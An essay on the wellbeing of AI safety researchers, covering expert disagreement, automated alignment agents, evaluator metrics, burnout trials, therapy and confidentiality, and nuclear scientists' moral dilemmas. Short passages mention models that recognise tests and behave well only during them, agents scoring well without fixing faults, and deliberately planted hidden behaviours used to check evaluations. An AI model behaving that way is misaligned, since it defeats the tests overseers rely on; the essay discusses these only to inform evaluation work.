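Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. An AI model inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience served as judges. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised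 their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which were fewer than one in five. The team then kept only the strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model matched the experts' choices on 60% of these pairs.

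The 77% is therefore how often experts agree on the clearest cases. The 53% is closer to the agreement a researcher would get by asking a colleague for a quick opinion, but experts who agree that rarely can still be right more often than chance. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two experts each pick it 80% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree only 68% of the time. By the same calculation, 53% agreement would fit experts who are each right about 62% of the time.

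The task was also hard in ways that ordinary research isn't. One model wrote all the proposals, so some pairs may have been equally good. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the text. But more reading time might not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

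Experts in other fields disagree too. In 2014, the organisers of a leading machine learning conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. But a machine learning researcher whose paper is rejected can often show that her system scores higher than the old one, while a safety researcher may have only experts' opinions to go on.

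She can make those opinions more useful by asking two people who know her area to read the proposal carefully, discuss it and say how confident they are. If they still disagree, she should ask what each expects to happen, since she may be able to test those predictions. A single lukewarm review is a poor reason to conclude that her work is worthless.

### When AI agents do the research

Some safety research does have clear scores, and AI agents have become very good at it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it, checked the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours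 to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

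The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They also tested only faults that people already know how to measure.

The 28 researchers' feelings about the result were not reported, so its effect on anyone's sense of being needed has to be inferred. Someone who takes pride in inventing training methods could easily feel replaceable, and may feel bitter about it if she has given up another career for this one. Someone who feels guilty about every free evening might be relieved that the agents carry on without her. The same person could have both reactions in one week.

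People still have plenty to do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents also outperformed human researchers, yet the paper says that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the measures, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine what the agents find.

This arrangement may make the lack of feedback worse. Agents do best where a score shows whether an idea worked, and those are the tasks that gave human researchers a clear sense of progress. People would be left with more of the work that is hard to judge, such as deciding whether a score measures the right thing. Supervising the agents may not be satisfying either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about research at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred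 batches of jargon-filled output. Researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression. A manager who gives the measurable tasks to agents would do well to leave each person at least one project to carry through to a result.

### Small wins and daily progress

In *Small Wins* (1984), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that calling a problem enormous makes people tense, and that very tense people notice less and fall back on old habits. He suggested that people overwhelmed by a problem's size look for small wins, which are concrete, finished results of moderate importance. A small win lowers the stakes, requires less of people and lets them see that they already have the skills for it.

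One of Weick's examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. He had a mandate to clean up the whole environment, but he began with water pollution because he had found an 80-year-old law he could use. On the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five large cities, and this early progress gave the agency something to build on.

Weick acknowledged that small wins seldom lead step by step to a goal. They are scattered, and people often see a pattern in them only afterwards. He also admitted that the approach probably contains "a grain of denial", which he thought useful if it calmed people enough to think. That denial is riskier for someone whose job is to notice danger. Weick supported his argument for small wins with examples and with research on related topics, not with a trial.

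Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer collected more direct evidence on how progress feels. For the research behind *The Power of Small Wins* (2011), they emailed a short survey at the end of each working day to 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies. The projects lasted just over four months on average and included inventing kitchen gadgets and solving computing problems for a hotel chain. Participants returned nearly 12,000 entries, in which they rated their mood and motivation and described what had stood out that day.

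People had made progress on 76% of their best days and had a setback on 13%. They had a setback on 67% of their worst days and made some progress on 25%. Of the events that hardly affected the project, 28% still had a major effect on how people felt about it. One programmer, for example, was delighted to have fixed a bug after nearly a week.

Amabile and Kramer point out that these are correlations, and that good moods probably help people make progress as well as the reverse. They measured daily feelings, not burnout. They found that finishing tasks didn't help people who thought the tasks were irrelevant. One designer's mood sank when his team discussed options that might make weeks of his work useless. The diaries therefore support making progress visible in AI safety, but only for people who can believe that the progress matters. Safety researchers often lack the kind of check a programmer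 has when she runs her program and sees that the bug is gone.

### An evaluator who finishes every test on time

Suppose an evaluator runs 12 tests on each new model before its release. She has finished all 12 on time for four releases, and her manager brings a cake to celebrate. The numbers below are invented, and in practice she would know only the first row.

| | First release | Fourth release |
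|---|---|---|
| Tests finished on time | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chance that the model has a dangerous ability | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that her tests would find it | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that she catches a danger | 1.6% | 6% |
| Chance that a danger gets past her | 0.4% | 4% |

By the fourth release, a danger is ten times as likely to get past her. She is also almost four times as likely to catch one, so her work is worth more than before if the company acts on what she finds. The higher risk therefore doesn't mean that she is failing, nor do 12 finished tests mean that all is well. She can do something about the fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, but she can't see that fall in her record of finished tests.

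Running more tests may not help. If each of the 12 had a 40% chance of missing a danger, independently of the rest, all of them would miss it about once in 60,000 times. But the tests may share a weakness, for example if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Then all 12 could miss the danger together 40% of the time. A thirteenth test with the same weakness would give her another small win but no extra protection.

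Another of Weick's examples shows how a record can mislead. The Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, won 88 games and lost 27 under their coach. They won 59 of 60 against teams with losing records, but only 29 of 55 against stronger ones. Weick admired this consistency, and it makes sense in a league where every win counts the same. But an evaluator of AI models who keeps succeeding on easy tests may still miss the one ability that matters.

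Leaders can also manufacture wins. Weick describes with approval how the organiser Saul Alinsky had a demoralised neighbourhood group protest for a medical service he knew they could have had just by asking. The victory gave them new energy. A manager could do the same for a tired safety team by setting targets it can't miss, and this might help for a few weeks. But the team would also learn to feel safe for no reason, and its members would probably stop trusting the manager when they found out.

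Counting small wins helps the evaluator if the count can also go down. If she has found and fixed a flaw in a test, she has good reason to be pleased, whether overall risk is rising or falling. She should worry if she has had only wins for a year, or if she chose the measure because it was easy to meet.

### Measures a person can influence

The evaluator could ask a colleague to secretly train dangerous behaviours into some copies of a model, then see how many her tests find. Her tests could fail, and the behaviours they miss would show her what to repair. The result would be far better evidence of whether her tests work than finishing on time. However, with only ten altered copies, the difference between finding eight and finding six could easily be luck, and real dangers may be harder to spot than planted ones.

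She could also borrow a precaution from Chen and colleagues, who judged their agents partly on a test the agents had never seen, because an agent can learn to score well without fixing the fault. People can fool themselves in the same way, so if she spends the spring improving her tests against behaviours she knows about, a colleague should choose different behaviours for the check in June.

A safety researcher may benefit most from recording whether each result changed someone's decision. Before starting a test, she can ask the person who will receive the result what they would do if the model failed. If they would release it anyway, she finds out before spending two weeks on the test. Afterwards, she can write down what they did. She might find that 3 of her 20 results this year led the company to delay a release or add a safeguard.

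She only partly controls this measure, because someone else makes the decision, but she can control whether the result reaches the right person in time and in plain language. She should also count results that would have changed the decision if they had come out differently, since a test that finds nothing may still have been worth running. If she counts only changed decisions, she will be tempted to make her findings sound more alarming than they are. A changed decision can also be a bad one, though it is still a better sign of progress toward a safer world than a finished test.

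Other people in the field need different records. A policy researcher can note which of her proposals made it into a bill and who asked for them. A theorist may wait years for her work to have any practical use, but she can note when another researcher builds on her argument or finds a flaw in it, which is also progress even if it doesn't feel that way at first.

After a year, the evaluator's record may show that no result changed a decision or could have changed one. In that case, she should take the record to her manager and ask for tests that someone will use, rather than put off that conversation by celebrating another twelve finished tests.

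## What employers can do

An evaluator who asks to work on tests that someone will use needs a manager who can change her job. Employers can also change a job by adding staff or cutting work. If two testers are doing the work of three, an employer can hire a third person or drop a third of the tests. Or it can leave the job as it is and help the testers cope, with a meditation app, a resilience course or six sessions with a therapist. Apps and courses are the more common choice, probably because an employer can buy them without changing anyone's plans.

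### Trials with doctors

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of doctors. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 20 comparisons, most from randomized trials, covering 1,550 doctors. Twelve tested programmes for individual doctors, such as mindfulness, exercise or communication training. The other eight tested changes the hospital or clinic made to the work, most often to shifts or workload.

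| What the programme targeted | Comparisons | Effect on burnout, in standard deviations | Average exhaustion score (17.9 without a programme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 12 | −0.18 | 16.2 |
| The job | 8 | −0.45 | 13.9 |
| Either | 20 | −0.29 | 15.1 |

The exhaustion score runs from 0 to 54, so even the four-point fall from changing the job is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, about 67% of doctors whose job changed would be less exhausted than the average doctor in the comparison group, as would 57% of those who went through a personal programme. If a programme had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

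A gap this wide would appear about one time in 25 if the two approaches worked equally well. Panagioti and colleagues urge caution because the trials differed in other ways, and no trial randomly assigned some doctors to a course and others to a job change. The categories also overlap. One of the eight job changes, at the Mayo Clinic, gave doctors an hour of paid time every two weeks for discussion groups that included mindfulness.

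The trial with the most weight in the analysis is easier to interpret. It compared two-week and four-week stretches of duty at an American teaching hospital, and doctors were less burnt out on the shorter stretches (−0.44). In another trial, interns on night duty got five protected hours to sleep. They seemed to benefit a little (−0.24), but that could have been chance.

### What newer studies add

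*Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, July 2026), a review of 54 studies, is more favourable to personal programmes. Most of the 39 studies that tested help for individuals reported some benefit. Only seven studies tested organisational changes alone. Their results were mixed, and the reviewers rated that evidence as very uncertain.

This contrast is partly due to what researchers choose to test. They can assign nurses to a mindfulness course fairly easily, but few hospitals will let them halve the workload on randomly chosen wards. The shortage of trials makes it uncertain whether changing the job helps, but doesn't show that it fails.

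The evidence for personal programmes is also weaker than it looks. Of the 41 studies that measured effectiveness, 34 found an improvement on at least one important outcome, but many measured several outcomes. If a useless programme has a 5% chance of appearing to help on each of five unrelated measures, it has a 23% chance of appearing to help on at least one. Jacob and colleagues judged only 7 of the 40 randomized trials to be at low risk of bias. Benefits may also fade. In a Vietnamese trial, online cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression after three months but not after seven.

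Mulfinger, Jarczok and colleagues tested the two approaches together in *Effectiveness of a multilevel intervention to improve mental health of hospital workers* (2025). They randomly assigned 18 groups of staff at three German hospitals, 415 people in all, to a programme or a waiting list. Managers learned how to lead without adding to stress. Other staff could take sessions on staying healthy or on combining work and family, and round tables passed common complaints to the people in charge. After 11 months, the programme had made no detectable difference to strain or wellbeing.

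Few people took part fully in the leadership course, and the pandemic began soon after the first questionnaire. The course also didn't add staff or cut the workload in hospitals that were already understaffed. Its results are therefore weak evidence against reducing workloads, but they should discourage anyone who hopes to use a leadership course instead.

Reviewers disagree on what counts as an organisational change. *Effectiveness of organization-directed interventions on healthcare professionals' well-being* counts light-emitting glasses and motivational messages as organisational interventions. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* lists workshops, discussion groups and training among the measures that worked. A director who reads that organisational changes reduce burnout could therefore think that booking another workshop follows the evidence.

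Mulfinger and colleagues cite an overview of 52 earlier reviews, in which Aust and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that it helps to change working hours and how people's tasks are organised. Personal programmes probably give some people modest relief for a few months.

### Wellbeing programmes and shorter weeks in ordinary workplaces

People who volunteer for a mindfulness trial may be unusually keen on mindfulness. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming of the University of Oxford instead studied programmes that employers offer to everyone. He used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. Those who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and similar programmes were no better off than those who hadn't.

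The survey measured everyone only once, so its result has another possible explanation. For example, stressed staff in an office might score 50 out of 100 for wellbeing while everyone else scores 60. If the stressed staff all take a course that raises their scores to 60, a survey afterwards would find no difference between them and the staff who didn't take it, even though the course worked.

Fleming tried to address this problem in an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023). He compared participants with non-participants who reported similar amounts of stress from work, and still found no clear benefit. This makes a large hidden benefit less likely but doesn't rule one out. Volunteering was the exception. People who had volunteered through work reported better wellbeing, but this may be because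 cheerful people are more willing to volunteer.

The same paper also reports correlations between working conditions and wellbeing. Unrealistic time pressure and bullying had the strongest links with poor wellbeing. People who understood their duties and had a say in how they did them scored about a standard deviation higher on wellbeing than people who didn't. Flexible hours and working from home had the weakest links.

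The largest recent study of a change to the job tested a four-day week. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months. The organisations kept everyone on full pay and reorganised the work beforehand to make it more efficient. Average burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with no similar fall at 12 comparison companies. People whose hours fell most improved most.

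Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that stress fell, although the researchers had wondered whether cramming the same work into less time would wear people out. But the companies had volunteered, so they were probably the ones with the most wasted time to cut and the most enthusiastic managers. Staff who wanted to keep the extra day off also had a reason to give positive answers. An AI safety nonprofit could run the same experiment for six months if it first decides which meetings and projects to drop.

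### How psychological debriefing became standard practice

Employers often adopt a practice because a more established profession uses it. Psychological debriefing shows why that is risky. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes it as support in the days after a traumatic event, meant to prevent PTSD and usually given in a single session of one to three hours. People went over what had happened and how they felt, and the session leader told them that such reactions were normal. By 2002, debriefing was standard clinical practice after traumatic events, according to *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002).

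Practitioners understandably believed in debriefing because they saw people recover after it, but many people recover from trauma without any help. If 100 passengers in a train crash are all debriefed, and 30 have nightmares in the first week but only 10 still have them three months later, the counsellor has seen 20 people recover and has probably received some grateful letters. Perhaps those 20 would have recovered anyway, and the counsellor can't find out without a comparison group that had no debriefing.

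In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that a single session of one-to-one debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, people who had been debriefed had about 2.5 times the odds of PTSD a year later compared with people who had not. If 10% of people would have had PTSD without debriefing, those odds mean about 22% would have it after debriefing. The reviewers concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease".

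Most of the trials were of poor quality, and the sign of harm at one year comes from a single trial, so the evidence that debriefing doesn't help is much stronger than the evidence that it hurts. Debriefing might cause harm by making people relive the event before they are ready. The review also doesn't establish whether a group session helps a rescue team that already works together. Rose and colleagues suggest instead checking later who has symptoms and treating those people.

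AI safety has few traumatic events of this kind, but managers may want to gather everyone after a frightening test result and ask how they feel. A meeting to work out what happened and what to do next is useful for other reasons, but nobody should have to describe their fears in it. There is little evidence that debriefing prevents burnout either. One trial that Panagioti and colleagues included gave first-year doctors three one-hour debriefing sessions about stress at work and found no benefit, though with only 31 participants it could have missed a real effect.

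Serious professionals used debriefing for decades, but that did not show it worked. With debriefing, as with any practice they borrow, AI safety organisations should ask what happened to similar people who went without it.

### What aid agencies ask of themselves

The Antares Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, worked with the CDC and aid agencies on guidelines for managing stress among humanitarian workers. Under the guidelines, an agency should start with a written policy. Before a posting, it should check whether people are ready and train them to handle stress. During the posting, managers should watch for signs of strain, offer regular support and have a plan for helping staff after a crisis. At the end, the agency should help people prepare to leave and go home, and keep supporting those harmed by the work.

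The guidelines are voluntary, and it is unclear how many agencies follow all of them. No trial seems to have tested the whole set, and the evidence for individual guidelines is uneven. For example, support from the organisation is generally associated with less burnout, but it made no visible difference to local staff in Kosovo.

Desk researchers may get even less. The University of Bristol's *Do no harm* summarises a survey of more than 250 British academics who study mental health, often by reading or hearing distressing accounts. Nearly half wanted training in how to handle difficult topics, but few had received any. Only a small fraction had a written plan for their own wellbeing, though many wanted one. *Do no harm* recommends such plans, along with regular debriefs and supervision. These suggestions are sensible, but they are based on what people asked for rather than on evidence that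 they work.

The most useful idea for AI safety is to plan for the beginning and end of a posting as well as the middle, and it applies to a twelve-week fellowship too. Before the fellowship starts, the organisers can tell a fellow who will be testing models what sort of material she will read and let her choose another project. They should be wary of asking about her psychiatric history when deciding whether to admit her. On the last day, she may lose her income, desk, housing and most of her daily company at once. Aid workers' depression was still high three to six months after they came home, so the organisers should keep checking on her after she leaves. A phone call a month later would take little effort.

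### Small organisations and new managers

An aid agency with thousands of staff can employ a department to do all this. Many AI safety organisations are small and only a few years old. Someone who was a researcher last year may now manage three people without ever having had a good manager. Short contracts also mean that those people may leave before they and their manager have learned to work together.

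The university organiser who spent the summer at Constellation heard that several residents on the same programme were surprised by how badly some senior people handled ordinary collaboration. These senior people left expectations unclear, communicated poorly and forgot things that weren't urgent, though some of them were excellent in an emergency. The organiser wondered whether a field preoccupied with disaster rewards people for responding to crises and makes ordinary management seem unimportant. These are a few complaints from one place, and junior staff everywhere complain about their managers.

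Bad management is worth fixing even if it is no worse than elsewhere. A fellow who spends a week unsure what her manager wants has lost one of her fellowship's twelve weeks. If Fleming's correlations reflect real effects, clear duties would help her more than flexible hours.

A researcher's manager could start each week by naming the result that matters most and something that can wait. Choosing what can wait is harder, because everything in AI safety can seem urgent, but without that choice the manager has only added to the researcher's list. The manager could also say when they will next read the researcher's work, and then read it that day.

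A testing team could try the American hospital's shorter stretches of duty. If four evaluators all work intensively for the four weeks before a release, the manager might instead have two of them cover the first fortnight and two the second, while the other two do slower work. At least two people then need to know how to run each test. A team with one specialist in biological weapons can't rotate her out, so it has to train someone else first or accept fewer tests. The rota also doesn't reduce the total amount of testing, so if the job takes four people working full-time for four weeks, the release has to wait or some tests have to be dropped.

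Small organisations have the advantage of being able to change quickly. A director of six people can cancel a project without a committee, whereas a hospital may take a year to change a rota.

The staff responsible for fellows' wellbeing usually have too little time and mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Someone who works 20 hours a week for 60 fellows has at most 20 minutes a week for each. These staff are usually not trained counsellors. A programme that can't afford more of their time could have them focus on spotting bad matches between fellows and supervisors in the first fortnight, when there is still time to change them.

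### Therapists, coaches and peer groups

Even if their jobs improve, AI safety workers will still have some reasons to see a therapist, and they already have several places to look for one. The Mental Health Navigator, a directory for people in effective altruism, lists about 80 therapists, coaches and other providers. Readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* have a similar list.

The main problem may be finding a suitable provider rather than a shortage of them. One coach who had worked for nearly five years reported about a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community outside conferences and took on fewer than half of them, though the coach admitted to not pushing for clients. A person in the field who had been looking for a therapist found the directories of limited use. These accounts can both be true, because a tired person can't tell from a list of 80 names who has a free hour,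 who may legally treat someone in her state or who will take a fear of AI seriously.

An employer can search for therapists once on behalf of all its staff. It could find four or five who are taking new clients, ask how they would treat someone whose fear may be reasonable, and let staff attend sessions during working hours. Staff should be able to book without telling their manager, and the bill should show the number of sessions but not who attended.

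Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, offers a cheaper form of help. Participants meet in small groups and guide one another through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy or internal family systems, a therapy that treats conflicting feelings as parts of a person. The groups are currently free because of a grant, and the organisation says its main difficulty is reaching people. It was planning to prioritise AI safety workers in a round starting in November 2026.

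Its operations lead says that earlier participants may have gained four to eight productive hours a week, or 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, which would be a very large gain from a free course. But the estimate is the provider's own, and the participants came from effective altruism and similar circles, not from AI safety in particular. People also tend to join such a group when things are going badly, and some would have recovered by the end without it. The organisation could check the effect by using a waiting list, choosing at random who starts in November and who starts in March, and comparing the two groups' working hours in February.

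Groups without a professional could still work reasonably well. Jacob and colleagues describe a Dutch trial that compared a taught mindfulness course with a self-guided digital one and found no advantage for the taught course after six months. Participants in both improved, but the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either course caused the improvement. An employer who wants to offer mindfulness might as well start with the cheaper, self-guided course. Someone with severe depression or suicidal thoughts needs a professional from the start.

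### What a researcher may tell her therapist

Some AI safety workers feel they can't tell an outside therapist what is distressing them. They may have signed a nondisclosure agreement, or they may know something that could help a criminal if it spread, such as how to get a model to give advice on making a pathogen.

Therapist confidentiality rules don't release a patient from a promise of confidentiality to her employer, though people sometimes assume they can tell a therapist anything. The rules bind the therapist, who has a professional duty to keep what patients say confidential, with exceptions such as a serious threat to someone's life. In 1996 the US Supreme Court also ruled that federal courts generally can't force therapists to reveal what patients tell them.

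Company agreements commonly forbid staff to share confidential information without permission with anyone outside the company, which includes therapists. Some make exceptions for lawyers. US law also protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't cover telling a therapist for the sake of one's health. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, so official secrets law also applies to them.

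Confidentiality restrictions are narrower than they feel. No large AI company is known to forbid its staff from seeing a therapist, and a nondisclosure agreement covers information rather than emotions. A researcher can tell a therapist that a test result frightened her and that her manager wants her to sign off on the release. The therapist can help without knowing the model's name or score.

Leaving confidential details out of therapy works less well when a researcher needs to know whether her fear is reasonable. If she believes a model is dangerous and her colleagues disagree, a therapist who can't hear the evidence can help her cope with the disagreement but not work out who is right. For that, she needs someone inside the organisation who is allowed to see the evidence and has no stake in the model's release.

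An employer could also have a few therapists sign confidentiality agreements so that staff can speak more freely. Staff might reasonably wonder whether these therapists report to the company, so the contract should say that they don't, in a section staff can read. Some people will still prefer a therapist with no connection to their employer, and a good arrangement would pay for either.

The simplest improvement is a page of plain-language examples of what staff may and may not discuss. Permitted topics might include their workload, fears, conflicts with colleagues and the general nature of their job, but not unreleased results, security measures or dangerous technical details. A lawyer could draft it in an afternoon. Without it, careful employees will guess what is allowed, and the most conscientious will probably say the least.

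The page should also mention peer groups, where more caution makes sense. The other members of a Rethink Wellbeing group have no professional duty of confidentiality enforced by a licensing body, and one of them may work for a competitor.

### Whether the money should go to research instead

A donor who gives $100,000 to prevent a catastrophe may reasonably be dismayed that it paid for therapy and a manager, especially since people who sell wellbeing programmes exaggerate the returns. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2017 that British employers got back about £4 for each £1 they spent on mental health. Fleming traced the estimate to seven sources, some of which repeated the same results. Only two contained original results on a wellbeing programme, and one of those was about telephone treatment for depression. In the United States, two large randomized trials of general wellness programmes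 found few benefits or none.

Keeping experienced staff is a better argument for this spending. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year. When one leaves, the nonprofit loses about half a year's work, worth $100,000, while the post is empty and the replacement learns the job. These invented numbers show how much each kind of spending has to achieve.

| Yearly spending | Cost | Departures it must prevent to pay for itself | Or extra output per researcher |
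|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 of therapy for each researcher | $60,000 | 3 every five years | 36 minutes a week |
| One more manager | $200,000 | 2 a year | 2 hours a week |

Either could easily be worth the money or a waste of it. If only one researcher leaves in a typical year, a manager can't prevent two departures, so he would have to justify most of his salary by improving the other researchers' work. A donor should also ask where researchers go when they leave, because if one moves to another AI safety organisation, the nonprofit loses half a year's work but she still works in the field.

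Short timelines strengthen the argument for retaining researchers. If only the next three years matter, a post that produces nothing for six months loses a sixth of its remaining value. An experienced researcher who leaves also takes knowledge that a newcomer may not have time to acquire.

Some evidence suggests that changing the job helps retain staff. Jacob and colleagues describe a 2019 American study by Prasad and colleagues in which reducing time pressure was associated with less burnout and less intention to leave. The effect on intention to leave was small to moderate (0.345) and barely statistically significant, and many people who say they intend to leave end up staying. The reviewers call the study a randomized trial in one place and a non-randomized evaluation in another, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

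A director can therefore make a modest case to the donor. She should start with changes that would improve the research anyway, such as dropping weak projects and telling people what she expects of them, which take her time but little money. She can then offer therapy to those who want it and report each year how many people left, where they went and what reason they gave. She may be able to improve the hours or pay that cause some people to leave, but a better manager or free therapy is unlikely to change the minds of those who leave because they think the organisation itself is doing harm.

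## Working inside the industry one fears

An employee who thinks her company is doing harm has a problem that more rest won't solve. Suppose a tester at an AI company comes back rested from a two-week vacation. When her manager asks her to sign off on a model that she thinks the company shouldn't release, she is no closer to knowing whether she should sign.

A conflict of conscience can last as long as the job does. Rest is still worth trying first, because a burnt-out person can mistake her cynicism about work for a moral objection. If the objection is gone after a proper holiday, she was probably just exhausted, but if it is as strong as ever, she should take it seriously.

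Moral injury, the lasting distress of having violated one's own moral beliefs, may be too strong a term for what the tester feels. The coordinator who closed the feeding centre knows that she turned families away, whereas the tester has at most added to a risk and may not find out for years whether any harm resulted. Nobody seems to have measured moral injury among staff at AI companies, so the best evidence comes from hospitals.

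### Moral injury among health workers

In 2023, Victoria Williamson and colleagues reported on 12,965 clinical and non-clinical staff surveyed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The staff worked at 18 of the trusts that run England's National Health Service hospitals and mental health services. The survey questions covered events that could cause moral injury, such as doing or witnessing something that seemed wrong, or feeling betrayed by people the staff member had trusted. Nurses with symptoms of a mental disorder had about 2.7 times the odds of reporting such events as nurses without symptoms. Doctors with symptoms differed from other doctors only in reporting more betrayal.

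Prianka Padmanathan and colleagues used the same project to study suicidal thoughts in 17,394 staff, some of whom answered again six months later. At the start, about 11% had experienced such thoughts in the previous two months. They were more common among staff who had been through morally injurious events, felt unsupported by their managers, or lacked confidence in raising safety concerns. Among those without suicidal thoughts at first, 11% reported them six months later. For clinical staff, doubting that anyone would deal with safety concerns predicted such thoughts independently of the other factors.

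The follow-up makes this stronger evidence than a single survey, though a person becoming depressed may lose faith in her employer before she notices other symptoms. The outcome was also suicidal thoughts rather than moral injury. Still, the result suggests that to support staff, leaders have to act on what they report. A manager who listens kindly to the tester but releases the model unchanged may not have helped her much.

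### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Nuclear weapons scientists are a closer precedent than nurses, because they built the thing they feared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on the atomic bomb in Britain because he thought that Germany might build one and that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He moved to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944.

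In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. His reason for being there was gone, so he asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve.

Security officers confronted Rotblat with a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviets. He showed that much of it was false, but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and let them believe it was out of worry for his wife in Poland. His departure therefore put no pressure on anyone, and the project tested its first bomb less than seven months later. He went into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and shared the Nobel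 Peace Prize with them in 1995.

He wrote the essay forty years after the events, so he may have made his motives look simpler than they were. He said that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could come later. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how the bomb would be used.

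Some who stayed did object. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, at the project's Chicago laboratory, drafted a petition to President Truman. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the Allies had published their terms and Japan had refused to surrender. The petition went through official channels, but Groves held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

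Doubts were common at the Chicago laboratory. In a poll of 150 of its scientists that month, only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use, a vague term that could mean many things. A further 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers.

Neither Rotblat's departure nor the petition prevented the atomic bombings of August 1945. The effects came later and are harder to trace. Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December and lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy.

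### Whether the calm at Livermore was healthy

Forty years later, few weapons designers seemed troubled. Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, began fieldwork around the Livermore laboratory in the late 1980s. The designers he described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) included liberals and churchgoers, and most thought their work was plainly moral. They believed the laboratory built nuclear weapons so that nobody would dare to use them.

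Newcomers picked up this belief as they learned the job. Colleagues seldom debated ethics at work, and secrecy kept designers from discussing much of the job at home. Gusterson compared nuclear tests to initiation rites. A young designer would spend months preparing a device. If it performed as predicted, the designer gained standing among colleagues and came to feel that people had these weapons under control.

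The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton would have seen the same calm as a symptom. In the 1960s he interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and described "psychic numbing", a loss of feeling that had protected them amid the horror. He later argued that people who design nuclear weapons, or plan for their use, numb themselves too. In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), he and Eric Markusen compared these weapons designers and planners with doctors in Nazi Germany.

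Gusterson objected that Lifton's idea of numbing treats fear as natural and calm as needing explanation. He was right that weapons designers and activists both learned what to feel from their communities. Activists learned it from films, lectures and one another. Lifton's idea is also difficult to test, because even a designer's calm can be called numbness, while anguish seems to confirm the idea.

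To judge whether a calm person is suppressing doubt, it helps more to look at what she can do than at how calm she is. Suppose two designers sleep equally well. One can state the best argument against her work, reads about false alarms and near-accidents, and can name a discovery that would make her resign. The other changes the subject when these things come up. Only the second seems to be suppressing doubt. Rotblat would have passed this test in early 1944, since he knew which fact justified his work.

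Even healthy calm is not evidence that the work is right. The Livermore designers would have felt just as calm if deterrence had been about to fail. AI companies have a similarly reassuring belief, that careful people have to build the most powerful AI before careless people do. But a deterrent is meant to go unused, while AI companies build models to sell and their staff can see the consequences, which may be why so many of them sound frightened.

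### Two resignations from Anthropic

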